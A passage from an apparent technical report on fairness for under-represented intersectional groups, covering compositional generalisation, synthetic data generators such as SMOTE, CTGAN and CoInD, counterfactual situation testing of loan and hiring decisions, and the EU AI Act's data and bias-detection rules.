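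Starting from a model trained on other images is a partial solution. Given two combinations per value, the best of the pre-trained models that Uselis and colleagues tested was more than 90% accurate on at least one attribute in every dataset. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions, did best on shape. Both still improved with more combinations. The results are somewhat optimistic because they used the test combinations to choose the best version of each network.

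A later paper, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026), supports the focus on additivity. It proves that, under standard training, a model can generalise reliably to unseen combinations only if its features are additive and each attribute has its own direction, at right angles to the others. CLIP, DINO and the similar model SigLIP partly have this structure, and the models with more of it do better on unseen combinations.

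*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found that for image generators, too, the number of distinct combinations matters more than the size of the dataset. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) notes that larger models and datasets have not eliminated the loss of accuracy on unseen combinations. Giving a network a separate component for each attribute can reduce this loss. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero and Barbiero (2025) trained more than 5,000 vision models and report that this design improved accuracy by 23% with 16% more parameters.

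Models that connect images with language also have trouble with relations. Boulbarss (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, found that every model tested did poorly at combining objects with relations between them. For text alone, *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) attributes compositional generalisation to variety in the training examples. It also describes how to check a test by measuring separately how much the single elements and their combinations differ between training and test data. A good test changes the combinations but keeps the single elements about as common as in the training data.

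These experiments mostly involve shapes, objects and sentences, and they do not measure discrimination. They do suggest that a lender with money for 1,000 more files should look for files from groups missing from its data before adding more from groups it already has.

### Filters for several attributes

An earlier method applied the compositional idea to hiding attributes from a model. Bose and Hamilton (2019), in *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, wanted to let users of a recommendation service choose which attributes it should ignore. One user might choose only age, while another might choose both age and gender. Ten attributes give 1,024 possible combinations, too many to train a separate model for each.

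One method trains a separate filter for each attribute to remove information about that attribute from the list of numbers that represents a user. When a user selects several attributes, the method averages the outputs of the corresponding filters. During training, it selects attributes at random. A second network learns to predict the user's values for those attributes from the averaged output, while the filters learn to prevent this.

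On a set of film ratings, the filters reduced a classifier's AUC for identifying users' gender from 0.71 to 0.51, close to guessing, but raised the typical error in predicted ratings from 0.87 to 1.01. To test new combinations, Bose and Hamilton used data from Reddit, where the ten attributes were whether a user had commented in certain communities. They kept 10% of the combinations out of training. The filters worked almost as well on these as on the others, with a difference in AUC of 0.025. Only the combinations of attributes to hide were new in this test, so it does not show that a model can learn about a group of people it has never seen.

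Bose and Hamilton acknowledge that hiding each attribute does not guarantee fairness to intersectional groups. As in the earlier example, a lender could still approve only young women and older men.

### The objection from intersectionality

That gap leads to the main objection to additive methods. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term *intersectionality* in 1989 to describe how discrimination against Black women can differ from the sum of racism and sexism. One of her examples was a lawsuit against General Motors, which had hired white women but no Black women before 1964. The court refused to let the plaintiffs combine their claims of race and sex discrimination. A method that adds up single attributes could likewise miss discrimination specific to a combination of them.

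The face-analysis audit of 2018 shows how large the mistake can be. If the effects of sex and skin type simply added up, the error rate for darker-skinned women would equal the rate for darker-skinned men plus the rate for lighter-skinned women minus the rate for lighter-skinned men:

| Product | Sum (%) | Actual error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.0 + 1.7 − 0.0 = 7.7 | 20.8 |
| Face++ | 0.7 + 6.0 − 0.8 = 5.9 | 34.5 |
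| IBM | 12.0 + 7.1 − 0.3 = 18.8 | 34.7 |

The answer depends partly on the scale. If one combines IBM's error rates as odds instead of percentages, the predicted error rate is 78%, so the actual rate looks better than expected. Anyone who calls an effect additive therefore has to specify which quantity is being added.

CRM's assumption about how people appear in the data can hold even if the products' error rates, which the audit measured, are not additive. The photographs of darker-skinned women may be fully predictable from skin type and sex, even though the products failed on them far more often than the combined effects of those two attributes would suggest. In that case, an additive method could be a good remedy, because it would use information about each attribute from the other photographs.

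Loan files are less promising, because they reflect discrimination elsewhere. Suppose employers hire non-disabled women and disabled men but avoid disabled women. The average income of disabled women in the lender's files is then 22, not the additive estimate of 30.

Because the outcome is also an attribute, the assumption is stricter than it first seems. For two outcomes, it implies

P(Y = 1 | x, a) / P(Y = 0 | x, a) = k(a) × exp(E(x, 0) − E(x, 1))

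where k(a) depends on the group but not on the person's features, and the energies are those of the two outcomes. A change in someone's features must therefore shift the odds by the same factor in every group. If a career gap predicts default among men but usually reflects parental leave among women, the assumption fails even before disability enters the picture. It also fails if a disease has different signs in women and men.

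If the lender has no files on disabled women, one advantage is that the model cannot copy any extra prejudice clerks had against them. It can still learn prejudices that affected women or disabled people more generally.

One compromise is to allow some combined effects, at the cost of needing more groups. For the lender's four attributes, the smallest numbers are:

| Effects allowed | Groups needed, out of 80 |
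|---|---|
| Single attributes | 10 |
| Single attributes and pairs | 37 |
| Single attributes, pairs and triples | 68 |
| All combinations | 80 |

In the second row, a special effect for disabled women no longer causes errors, but the lender needs files on some disabled women to estimate it. Researchers have also tried assumptions between these extremes. In *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues assume that a few patterns explain most combined effects. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) points out that this kind of prediction can fail in basic ways when its structural conditions do not hold.

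### Testing additivity without the missing group

With data on only three of the four groups, the lender cannot test additivity. Any average income for disabled women is compatible with the other three averages, since an effect specific to disabled women could explain any difference from what additivity predicts.

If the lender has more than the minimum of ten groups out of the 80, it can hide one, estimate it from the others and compare the estimate with the real files. With only ten, this check doesn't work, because any hidden group lies outside the hull of the other nine. Covering every pair takes 20 suitably chosen groups, which gives the lender ten to spare for such checks.

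A failed check is strong evidence against additivity, but a passed check is weaker evidence for it. The reason a group is missing, such as discrimination that kept its members from applying, may also make it an exception. Neural networks add further uncertainty because they may develop compositional structure only for combinations they have seen. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) suggests this possibility, having found that networks represent information compositionally although they often generalise poorly to new combinations. If so, additive features among the seen groups would be little evidence of additivity in the missing ones.

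A small sample from the missing group is more informative, and it can be much smaller than a training set. If incomes within a group typically differ from the average by 5, the average income of 25 disabled women is accurate to within about 2, which is enough to distinguish the predicted 30 from an actual 22. The lender could find these women through a survey or by inviting applications, though volunteers may differ from the women who would otherwise apply. To check whether features predict repayment in the same way, the lender would also need to know who repaid, which takes longer and requires more people.

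Treatment is easier to test if a model makes the decisions. The lender can submit invented applications from all 80 groups that differ only in the protected attributes, and see whether the effects of those attributes add up. It cannot do this for decisions that clerks made years ago, and if the clerks never saw an application from a disabled woman, there is no record of how they would have treated her application.

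## Generating data for missing groups by combining attributes

A lender with few or no records of disabled women can also generate artificial ones and train any type of model on the enlarged dataset. But the artificial records contain only what the generator learned from real people's data and what its designers assumed. Simple generators imitate the scarce group's own records. Others use data from groups that share some of its attributes, either by mixing their records or by assuming that attributes combine in a regular way.

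### Oversampling and tabular generators

The simplest method, *oversampling*, duplicates records from scarce groups. SMOTE (2002) creates new records with values between those of similar existing ones. Given an applicant with an income of 28 and debts of 10, and a similar applicant with 32 and 14, it might add a third with 30 and 12. Later generators learn how the columns of a table vary together. CTGAN does this with two neural networks trained against each other. CART uses decision trees to fill in one column at a time, drawing each value from real records that resemble the new record in the columns already filled in.

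Panagiotou, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024), in *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness*, compared five generators on four datasets. In one test, they divided the Adult census income data by sex, race (white or other) and high or low income. Non-white women with high incomes made up only 0.5% of the data, or fewer than 200 records. In some versions, the generator made all eight combinations equally large, while in others it added only enough records to give every group of the same sex and race the same share of high earners as the largest group.

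| Training data | Accuracy (%) | Equalized odds gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records only | 86.7 | 0.205 | 0.221 |
| CART, equal shares of high earners | 85.4 | 0.162 | 0.163 |
| CTGAN, equal shares of high earners | 85.4 | 0.180 | 0.178 |
| SMOTE, equal shares of high earners | 85.3 | 0.181 | 0.167 |
| CART, equal cells | 82.5 | 0.252 | 0.243 |

CART reduced both gaps when it equalised the shares of high earners, but widened them when it made all the cells equal. Making the cells equal requires generating many more records, which Panagiotou and colleagues think increases the risk of unrealistic ones. They report only the gaps across all groups, so the result does not show how the model treated high-earning non-white women.

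CART also had mixed results when sex was the only protected attribute. Equalising the shares of high earners reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.178 to 0.117 but increased the equalized odds gap from 0.122 to 0.137. CART's clearest advantage is speed. It took 1.3 seconds to learn from Adult and generate 10,000 records, compared with more than three and a half minutes for CTGAN. *TABFAIRGDT* (2025), which presents a newer tree-based generator, also argues that simple models remain effective for tabular data and need less computing power.

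A generator can also distort the mix of groups. *MedEqualizer* (2025) compares three generators that were trained on the same hospital records but each produced a different mix. CTGAN generated far too few surviving white patients, especially older women, while HealthGAN got their share almost right.

### What generated records add to reweighting

If a generator were perfect, adding its records would have the same effect as giving more weight to the real ones, at least with unlimited data. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, show this and calculate the cost of an imperfect generator. Let ε_c be the generator's error in cell c, meaning the largest difference between the generated and true probabilities of any event. Let s_c be the share of the balanced dataset that consists of generated records for that cell. The total error is at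 most

ε = Σ_c s_c × ε_c

and the best model for the generated data makes at most 2ε more errors on truly balanced data than the best possible model.

In the earlier set of 1,000 loan files, the four cells contain 420, 180, 180 and 220 files. Raising them all to 420 takes 680 generated files, or 40% of the new total. If the generator's error is 0.1 in each cell, ε is about 0.04, and the model's error rate could be about 8 percentage points higher than the best model's. A cell's error adds more to ε when the cell needs more generated files, and the scarcest cells are usually the hardest to imitate.

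Even a perfect generator may leave a gap between the groups' true positive rates, since a model trained on balanced data can still make unequal predictions. Ma and colleagues propose adjusting the number of generated records cell by cell, keeping a change only if it narrows the gap on real data without lowering accuracy too much. In their simulations, this reduced the gap more than full balancing did. SMOTE also generally did better than reweighting, but the results became unstable when one group was extremely scarce.

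Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, tested these methods on predicting which patients admitted with heart failure will die in hospital. They trained three types of classifier on records from either a Boston hospital or Stanford, and tested them on 37,008 later stays at Stanford. They compared reweighting, oversampling, SMOTE and CTGAN, each of which gave the known ethnic groups equal influence. With the Boston data, this meant expanding 45 stays by Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, about six of which ended in death, to match 29,614 stays by white patients.

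None of the methods consistently improved the AUC within ethnic groups, and some lowered it. Without added data, the classifiers trained at Stanford identified fewer than 5% of the patients who died. CTGAN raised this share by 4 to 13 percentage points for some groups when the cutoff was a 50% risk of death, but not when Kumar and Rose chose cutoffs that maximised accuracy. Oversampling and reweighting improved detection for some groups with one type of classifier.

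Kumar and Rose's simulations suggest that extra records for the smaller group add nothing but noise when the same features predict the outcome in the same way in both groups. When these relationships differ, reweighting, oversampling and SMOTE help the smaller group, while CTGAN helps much less. Kumar and Rose recommend considering the simpler methods first and warn against using synthetic data as a substitute for recruiting more diverse patients.

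These results may not apply to images, because generated images of new patients did better in the medical trials described earlier. For tables, a generator trained only on a scarce group's records adds little new information about that group, so any more has to come from another source. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) likewise treats synthetic data as a way to adjust the training distribution, which does not increase statistical power.

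### Mixing records from parent groups

Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2024) generate data for a small group from larger groups in *Synthetic Data Generation for Intersectional Fairness by Leveraging Hierarchical Group Structure*. Dropping one attribute from a group's description gives a *parent group*. The parents of disabled women over 60 are disabled women, disabled people over 60 and women over 60. Each parent includes the smaller group and usually many other people.

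To generate a record for a group defined by p attributes, the method draws one record from each parent, all with the same outcome, and adds them with weights λ:

x_new = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λ_p x_p

Each record is a list of numbers that a neural network calculated from a text or image. For negative outcomes, Maheshwari and colleagues use a variant that treats the parents equally and learns a weight for each feature instead. All groups share the same weights because many groups have too few records to learn separate weights from.

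Training chooses the weights that make the new records resemble both the target group and its parents. It minimises

MMD(new, target) + Σ_i MMD(new, parent i)

where MMD, the *maximum mean discrepancy*, measures how much two sets of records differ. Its square is

average k within the first set + average k within the second − 2 × average k between them

where k measures the similarity of two records and is close to 1 if they are nearly identical. If the sets have the same distribution, records are as similar across the sets as within them, and the expected result is zero. The terms for the parents make the new records more varied.

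This differs from adding the effects of attributes. In the income example from the previous section, disabled men earn 34 on average and women without disabilities 36, but the additive estimate for disabled women is 30. An ordinary weighted average of a disabled man and a woman without disabilities falls between 34 and 36, because it does not subtract what the two groups have in common. The matching loss could correct this by making the weights add up to less than 1, but only if the lender has data on some real disabled women, so the method suits groups with little data better than groups with none.

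Maheshwari and colleagues tested it on tweets labelled for hate speech, photographs from CelebA, and written answers that reveal people's anxiety or skill with numbers. The table compares ordinary training with training on the enlarged data:

| Dataset | Balanced accuracy (%) | False positives, best group (%) | False positives, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 63 → 60 | 25 → 13 | 51 → 35 |
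| Hate speech | 81 → 81 | 18 → 6 | 46 → 36 |
| CelebA | 81 → 76 | 6 → 2 | 34 → 21 |
| Skill with numbers | 70 → 69 | 21 → 14 | 46 → 39 |

The worst group had fewer false positives on all four datasets. The gap between the best and worst groups shrank clearly only on CelebA, from 28 points to 19, and grew slightly for hate speech.

The classifiers also probably missed more positive cases. Balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on positive and negative cases, did not rise even though false positives fell, so accuracy on positive cases must have fallen. A moderator using the new hate speech classifier would wrongly remove fewer harmless tweets but probably leave more hateful ones online. Raising the cutoff of the original classifier would have a similar effect, so part of the improvement may have little to do with better data about small groups.

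### The control with unrelated parents

A control experiment raises further doubts about whether combining attributes was responsible. Maheshwari and colleagues replaced the parents of a group, such as European American men under 45, with those of the opposite group, African American women over 45. The generator then mixed records of, for example, African American women and women over 45. In another version, they used groups that share only one attribute with the target, such as all men.

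They compared the results on a score that combines the worst group's false positive rate with the ratio of the best group's rate to the worst group's. Lower scores count as fairer:

| Source of the new records | Anxiety | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Parent groups | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Parents of the opposite group | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Groups sharing one attribute | 0.43 | 0.32 |

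Using unrelated parents produced about nine tenths of the improvement on both datasets, so sharing attributes with the target group cannot explain most of it. The training loss still compared the new records with real members of the target group, which may have been enough to make the new records useful. Mixing records could also help by making it harder for the classifier to memorise individual people.

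The score is a poor measure of inequality. It falls when the best group's false positive rate drops by a larger percentage than the worst group's, which widens the relative gap between them.

On CelebA, the true parents outperformed the unrelated ones as the number of protected attributes grew to four. Composition may therefore matter more for highly specific groups, but this result comes from a single dataset. A lender that uses the method should run the same control on its own data before attributing any improvement to shared attributes.

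### Why ordinary diffusion models fail

A diffusion model offers a way to combine attributes without any images of the missing group. As it removes noise from an image x, it calculates a *score* s(x | c), the direction in which to change the image so that it looks more typical of the attributes c. To generate a blond woman, one can combine the scores for the two attributes and subtract the score for images in general, which would otherwise count twice:

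s(x | blond, woman) = s(x | blond) + s(x | woman) − s(x)

This is correct if the two attributes are independent given the image. But if the training data contains no blond women, the model learns "blond" only from men and "woman" only from women with other hair colours, so it associates blond hair with features of men's faces. In *Compositional World Knowledge Leads to High Utility Synthetic Data* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025), such a model generated some blond women with beards.

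A simplified version with two numbers per image shows the mistake. The first number describes hair colour and the second sex, and the images in each group cluster around these points:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Not blond | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Blond | (1, −1) | missing, should be (1, 1) |

The ordinary model places "blond" at (1, −1) and "woman" at (−1, 1). Combining their scores pulls each image toward both points, and most generated images end up between them instead of at (1, 1).

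Gaudi and colleagues correct this with a method called CoInD, which adds a penalty during training. For a randomly chosen pair of attributes i and j, the penalty is

λ × ‖s(x | c_i, c_j) − s(x | c_i) − s(x | c_j) + s(x)‖²

where λ sets its strength. The penalty is zero if the score for the pair equals the combination of the separate scores. If this holds for all four groups, the terms for single attributes cancel out:

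s(blond woman) = s(blond man) + s(other woman) − s(other man)

In the simplified example, that gives (1, −1) + (−1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (1, 1), which is the right place. CoInD thus applies the sum from the previous section to the generator instead of the classifier.

### Results for CoInD

In the main experiment, Gaudi and colleagues removed all images of blond women from the CelebA training data. With CoInD, 85% of the generated images had the requested hair colour and sex, compared with 41% for an ordinary diffusion model. They then generated 20,000 images, split evenly across the four groups, and trained a classifier on these images alone to recognise blond hair.

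| Training images | Method | Overall accuracy (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Ordinary training | 87.0 | 59.3 | 4.0 |
| Real | Group DRO | 91.7 | 86.3 | 71.7 |
| Real | Compositional risk minimization | 93.0 | 85.7 | 73.3 |
| Generated | Ordinary diffusion | 90.0 | 79.6 | 55.8 |
| Generated | CoInD | 84.1 | 84.0 | 80.7 |

CoInD had the highest worst-group accuracy and the lowest overall accuracy. About 85% of the people in the original training data are not blond, so always answering "not blond" would have been about as accurate overall as CoInD. CoInD's classifier did much better on blond people than that strategy would, but it made more mistakes on the common groups than the other methods did. Gaudi and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between making attributes independent and making images realistic.

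The comparison with compositional risk minimization is less conclusive than it looks in the table. The figures for methods that use real images come from the earlier study by Mahajan and colleagues, while CoInD's classifier was trained on images of only 64 × 64 pixels, so the conditions may have differed. Removing blond women was also the hardest of the four cases for compositional risk minimization.

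*CoInD* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025), which introduced the method, reports much worse results from a second experiment with CelebA, in which the missing group was smiling men. Classifiers detected both attributes in only about 9% of the images that CoInD generated for this group. The figure was 24% for a rival method that trains a separate model for each attribute, though its images were less realistic. Strengthening the "smile" part of the request made the smiles easier to detect, so many of the failures may have been faint smiles. Even so, a lender or hospital could not assume that CoInD would work for its own missing groups.

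The method can handle more than two attributes, at least in simple pictures. Gaudi and colleagues tested it on images of three-dimensional shapes with six attributes. The training data contained one starting combination and others that differed from it in a single attribute, like the ten groups from which the lender could estimate all 80. CoInD produced the right attributes in 91.1% of images of unseen combinations, compared with 51.6% for an ordinary diffusion model that combined scores in the same way. The penalty checks attributes only in pairs to save computing time, so it could miss a dependence that involves three or more.

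The penalty helped even with balanced data. When every combination of digit and colour was equally common, an ordinary diffusion model still learned a slight dependence between the two. Combining its separate scores produced the right digit and colour 98.2% of the time, compared with almost 100% for CoInD. Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments on loan decisions or medical records.

### When attributes are not independent

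Gaudi and colleagues restrict CoInD to attributes that do not cause one another. Protected attributes do not always meet this condition, since disability becomes more common with age. The outcome also counts as an attribute, so it can violate the condition too. For example, a disability may lead to lower pay and so to a missed loan repayment.

They also assume that the attributes can be read from the image, which makes the attributes independent once the image is known. Hair colour and sex are usually both visible in a photograph. Sex and disability cannot be read from income, which creates a problem even if sex and disability are unrelated in the population.

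Suppose the lender's four groups are equally common, with average incomes of 40, 34, 36 and the predicted 30, and a standard deviation of 5 in each group. Among applicants who earn 35, 62% of the men are disabled but only 38% of the women, because 35 is close to the average for disabled men and for women without disabilities. Sex and disability are therefore related among people with the same income, even though their effects on income add up exactly. CoInD would penalise a model for learning the true distributions. It may work better on loan files with enough other columns to reveal each attribute, but this would need testing.

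### Wrong labels and repeated training

All of these generators need each person's attributes and outcome. Maheshwari and colleagues warn that wrong or missing attributes could harm the people concerned even if the model seems fair. CoInD also needs a fixed list of attributes, and adding a new value means retraining the generator.

Wrong outcomes in the original data are just as serious. In the earlier example, prejudice accounted for 60 of the 220 refusals of women. If the lender uses these files to generate records of 200 more refused women, about 55 will resemble good applicants whom a clerk should have approved, which makes the prejudice look better supported than it was.

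Such errors can build up if generated data is used to train the next model. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studied a similar process, in which a model labels real examples and later versions learn from those labels. Suppose a dataset contains pictures of women in hospitals who could be doctors or nurses, and two thirds of them are nurses. A model that always gives the most likely answer labels every new picture "nurse", so the share of nurses in the data rises with each round. A model that randomly answers "nurse" two thirds of the time keeps the share constant.

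If each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the model, Taori and Hashimoto prove that the total increase in bias is at most

(m + k)/m × δ

where δ is the most that training can add to the bias of its data. If δ is 2 percentage points and people label half of the new examples, the increase never exceeds 4 points. If they label only a tenth, it could reach 20. In an experiment on describing who does what in a picture, gender bias grew considerably over repeated rounds.

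The proof assumes that the pictures remain real. The bound does not cover fully generated records, because their features can also drift. A lender can avoid much of this risk by marking generated records in its dataset description and training each new generator only on real records.

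## Testing decisions against a counterfactual comparison, and what the law requires

An applicant whom a lender turns down may still claim discrimination, however the lender has corrected or added to its data. Courts usually decide such claims by comparing her with a *comparator*, a person outside the protected group whose situation is otherwise similar. If the lender approved a man with the same income and debts, it has to explain why it rejected her. The comparator can be hypothetical, because real files rarely contain a perfect match.

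### From paired applicants to swapped names

Researchers first created comparators using human testers. In *situation testing*, two testers with matching qualifications, one from the protected group, apply for the same job or flat. *Correspondence studies* use invented written applications instead. In the best-known study, from 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered American job advertisements with résumés that had Black-sounding or white-sounding names. Résumés with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks.

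An employer would notice two identical résumés, so these studies have to vary other details and average over many applications. A language model that handles each request separately has no memory of earlier ones, so an auditor can submit the same résumé twice and change only the name.

Suppose an auditor does this with 200 résumés. The model invites 45 applicants under both names, 17 only under the white-sounding name and 5 only under the Black-sounding one. It rejects the rest under both names. If names had no effect, the 22 résumés with different results should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 17 to 5 would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

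Two 2026 audits mentioned earlier, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* and Abdullah X's study of Chilean surnames, work this way. However, a name can suggest class or age as well as ethnicity, so a difference in results does not show which of these the model responded to.

### Two kinds of comparator

A name swap leaves the rest of the résumé unchanged, including anything that discrimination has already affected. *Mutatis Mutandis* (Álvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) illustrates this with the example of a university that grants tenure based only on the number of publications. It turns down Clara and Mike, who each have 12, and gives tenure to Vincent, who has 18. Compared with Mike, Clara has no discrimination claim. But she is a mother, and research has found that parenthood reduces working time more for female academics than for male ones. If motherhood reduced her output by about six papers, Vincent is the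 better comparison, and she may have a claim.

Álvarez and Ruggieri call Mike a *ceteris paribus* comparator because everything except the protected attribute stays equal, as when one changes only the sex column of a loan file. Vincent is a *mutatis mutandis* comparator because whatever follows from the attribute changes too, as when one computes a full counterfactual record. Álvarez and Ruggieri do not claim that either is always right. The *mutatis mutandis* comparator requires a causal model, and someone has to decide whether the university must make up for the unequal division of childcare.

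### Counterfactual situation testing step by step

A single comparator may be a fluke, particularly if his application was close to the cutoff. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, therefore compare two groups of real applicants. For a woman who complains about a loan decision, the test has five steps:

1. **Build her counterfactual.** Use a structural causal model to work out what her salary and bank balance would have been if she were a man.
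2. **Find similar women.** Select the k women whose records are closest to her actual record.
3. **Find similar men.** Select the k men whose records are closest to her counterfactual record.
4. **Compare refusals.** Subtract the men's refusal rate p_t from the women's refusal rate p_c.
5. **Allow for chance.** Check whether the difference is larger than random variation would explain.

The distance between two records is the average difference across their features, with each difference divided by that feature's range. At the usual 5% significance level, the fifth step calculates

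p_c − p_t − 1.645 × √[(p_c(1 − p_c) + p_t(1 − p_t)) / k]

and counts the difference as significant if the result is above zero. A court could require a larger gap. Ordinary situation testing, as a data-mining method, differs only in the third step, where it selects the men closest to the woman's actual record.

Alvarez and Ruggieri demonstrate the test on 5,000 synthetic applicants, 1,712 of them women. Their equations lower women's salaries and balances, and the bank approves anyone for whom

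salary + 5 × balance > 225,000

The example is a woman with a salary of $35,000 and a balance of just under $8,000. Her male counterfactual has a salary of $50,796 and a balance of $13,852. Her score is below 75,000 and his is only 120,056, so the bank would have refused her with either score. The example therefore illustrates the first step but makes a weak case against the bank.

The test matters more for women nearer the cutoff. With k = 15, it flagged 233 women whom ordinary situation testing missed. These are the averages for their comparison groups:

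| Group | Salary ($) | Balance ($) | Score | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women similar to the complainant | 86,332 | 24,734 | 210,000 | 92 |
| Men similar to the complainant | 85,911 | 24,790 | 210,000 | 99 |
| Men similar to her counterfactual | 96,898 | 28,677 | 240,000 | 5 |

Ordinary situation testing compares the first two rows and finds no discrimination, because the bank also refuses men with low scores. The counterfactual version compares the first row with the third.

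### What the test found

Alvarez and Ruggieri also checked counterfactual fairness, which compares each woman only with her own counterfactual, and ran a version of their test that adds this pair to the two groups. The results for k = 15 were:

| Method | Women flagged | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situation testing | 55 | 44 |
| Counterfactual situation testing | 288 | 272 |
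| Counterfactual fairness | 376 | 241 |
| Counterfactual situation testing, with the woman and her counterfactual included | 420 | 272 |

The large gap between the first two rows is partly a result of how the experiment was set up. The synthetic data contained a penalty for women, and the test used the same equations that had generated the data. A real bank would not know the true equations, and using wrong ones would result in choosing the wrong men for comparison.

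The bank approved about 39% of the women and 61% of the men (13.5% and 40% of all applicants, respectively). Approving the 376 women who failed the counterfactual fairness check would raise the women's rate to 61% as well. In this simple case, then, counterfactual fairness and demographic parity coincide, as Rosenblatt and Witter argued.

Comparing groups helps to identify borderline cases. The bank refused one woman and would have approved her male counterfactual, but it also refused all 15 of the men most similar to him. The difference between the groups was not significant, so her case was weak evidence of a pattern.

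The last method flagged 44 women whom the counterfactual fairness check had cleared. Alvarez and Ruggieri present them as evidence that a model can be counterfactually fair and still discriminate. But the bank refused nobody in the male groups for these cases, so it must have approved the women's counterfactuals. It must also have approved the women, because passing the check means they got the same decision as their counterfactuals. They were just above the cutoff, and similar women were below it. The result reveals a problem for the women who were refused, and it is odd to count the successful applicants as victims.

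The result also depends on k, the size of each comparison group. As k rose from 15 to 250, the number of women flagged rose from 288 to 534, because larger groups include people less like the complainant. If the groups included everyone, the test would measure the demographic parity gap. Alvarez and Ruggieri expect courts or technical standards to set k, and note that 30 is common in situation tests without algorithms.

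They also applied the test to the law school data described earlier, with an invented admissions rule that accepts 2.3% of applicants. For race, the test flagged 256 people at k = 15, compared with 33 for ordinary situation testing. For sex, the two methods flagged 78 and 77 people.

Alvarez and Ruggieri then looked for non-white women who had suffered discrimination. Testing race and sex separately, and requiring both tests to find a difference, flagged 8 women. Treating "non-white woman" as a single attribute flagged 130. They say EU law recognises only the first kind of claim, so the gap supports the concern that the law overlooks intersectional groups. But the gap does not show a disadvantage specific to non-white women, because the causal model adds the effects of race and sex, and many of the 130 might have succeeded with a claim about race alone.

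### What a passed test leaves out

Suppose an employer's model rejects anyone with a career gap and invites half of the remaining applicants. Out of 100 men and 100 women, 80 men and 50 women have no gap, so the model invites 40 men and 25 women. It would pass any name-swap test, because changing the name on an application never changes the result. A test with adjusted comparators could detect the problem only if its causal model included the effect of sex on career gaps.

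Neither test covers people who never applied, perhaps because the employer advertised where few women would see the job. An audit of the model also doesn't cover decisions by the recruiter who interviews the people it selects. Small groups are hard to test. If a lender has files on only four disabled women over 60, it cannot find 15 women similar to one of them, and a smaller comparison could easily miss real discrimination.

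Alvarez and Ruggieri describe their results as *prima facie* evidence, meaning that a failed test is enough to require an answer but does not prove unlawful discrimination. They designed the test for indirect discrimination under EU law, where the bank can try to justify its rule. It might argue that a woman repays a loan from her actual salary, whatever she would have earned as a man. They add that causal fairness methods have yet to be used outside academic circles, so it is unclear how a court would treat them.

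### Data duties in the EU AI Act

These tests examine decisions after a model exists. The European Union's AI Act also regulates the data used to build it, if the system is *high-risk*. That category includes systems that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 10*, developers must manage their training, validation and test data in ways suited to the system's purpose. Among other things, they must:

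- consider where the data came from, how they prepared it and what they assume it measures;
- look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to prevent or reduce them;
- identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance, and how to address them.

Much of this would fit in a dataset description. The data must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. It must have suitable statistical properties for the people the system will be used on, and reflect the place and setting in which it will be used.

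None of this requires equal numbers from every group, but matching each group's share of the population may not be enough. If one ethnic group makes up 4% of a lender's applicants, a file of 1,000 people that matches this share includes 40 from that group, which may be too few to train or test a model for them.

Article 10's data duties were due to apply from August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. So no court can have enforced Article 10 against a lender or employer yet.

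### Using protected data to correct bias

The amendment also changed the rules on sensitive data. EU data protection law gives special protection to information on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, among other things, but not to sex or age. A lender can therefore usually record sex and age under the ordinary rules, but it needs a special legal basis to record ethnicity and most information about disability.

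Article 10 used to give developers of high-risk systems a legal basis for processing special categories of personal data to detect bias. The amendment replaced that paragraph with a broader version in a new Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and those that develop or use other AI systems. This permission is already available, although the data duties do not yet apply. A bank that buys a scoring model can now rely on it to check the model for ethnic bias, but Article 4a does not require the bank to do so. Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection* treats the extension as applicable from 2 February 2025, well before the amendment existed.

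It applies only if the processing is strictly necessary and other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", cannot serve the same purpose. The organisation must limit access to the data, protect it, keep it from other parties and record why it needed it. It must delete the data when it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

The first condition favours some of the methods in earlier sections. An auditor who sends invented applications to a model needs no data on real people's ethnicity, and neither does a program that swaps words in job references. Most other methods need real data on the protected attribute. Without it, a lender cannot estimate how ethnicity affects income or train a generator to produce records for an ethnic group missing from its dataset. The lender could then argue that synthetic data cannot replace the sensitive data it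 depends on.

The duty to delete is a bigger obstacle for repairs that continue after training. The repaired-income model described earlier needs each new applicant's protected attribute to adjust her income. A lender would have to collect sensitive data for every decision, which is hard to reconcile with a temporary exception for correcting bias. Compositional risk minimization fits the rule better because it needs attributes only for the people in the training data.

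### Could artificial records make a dataset representative?

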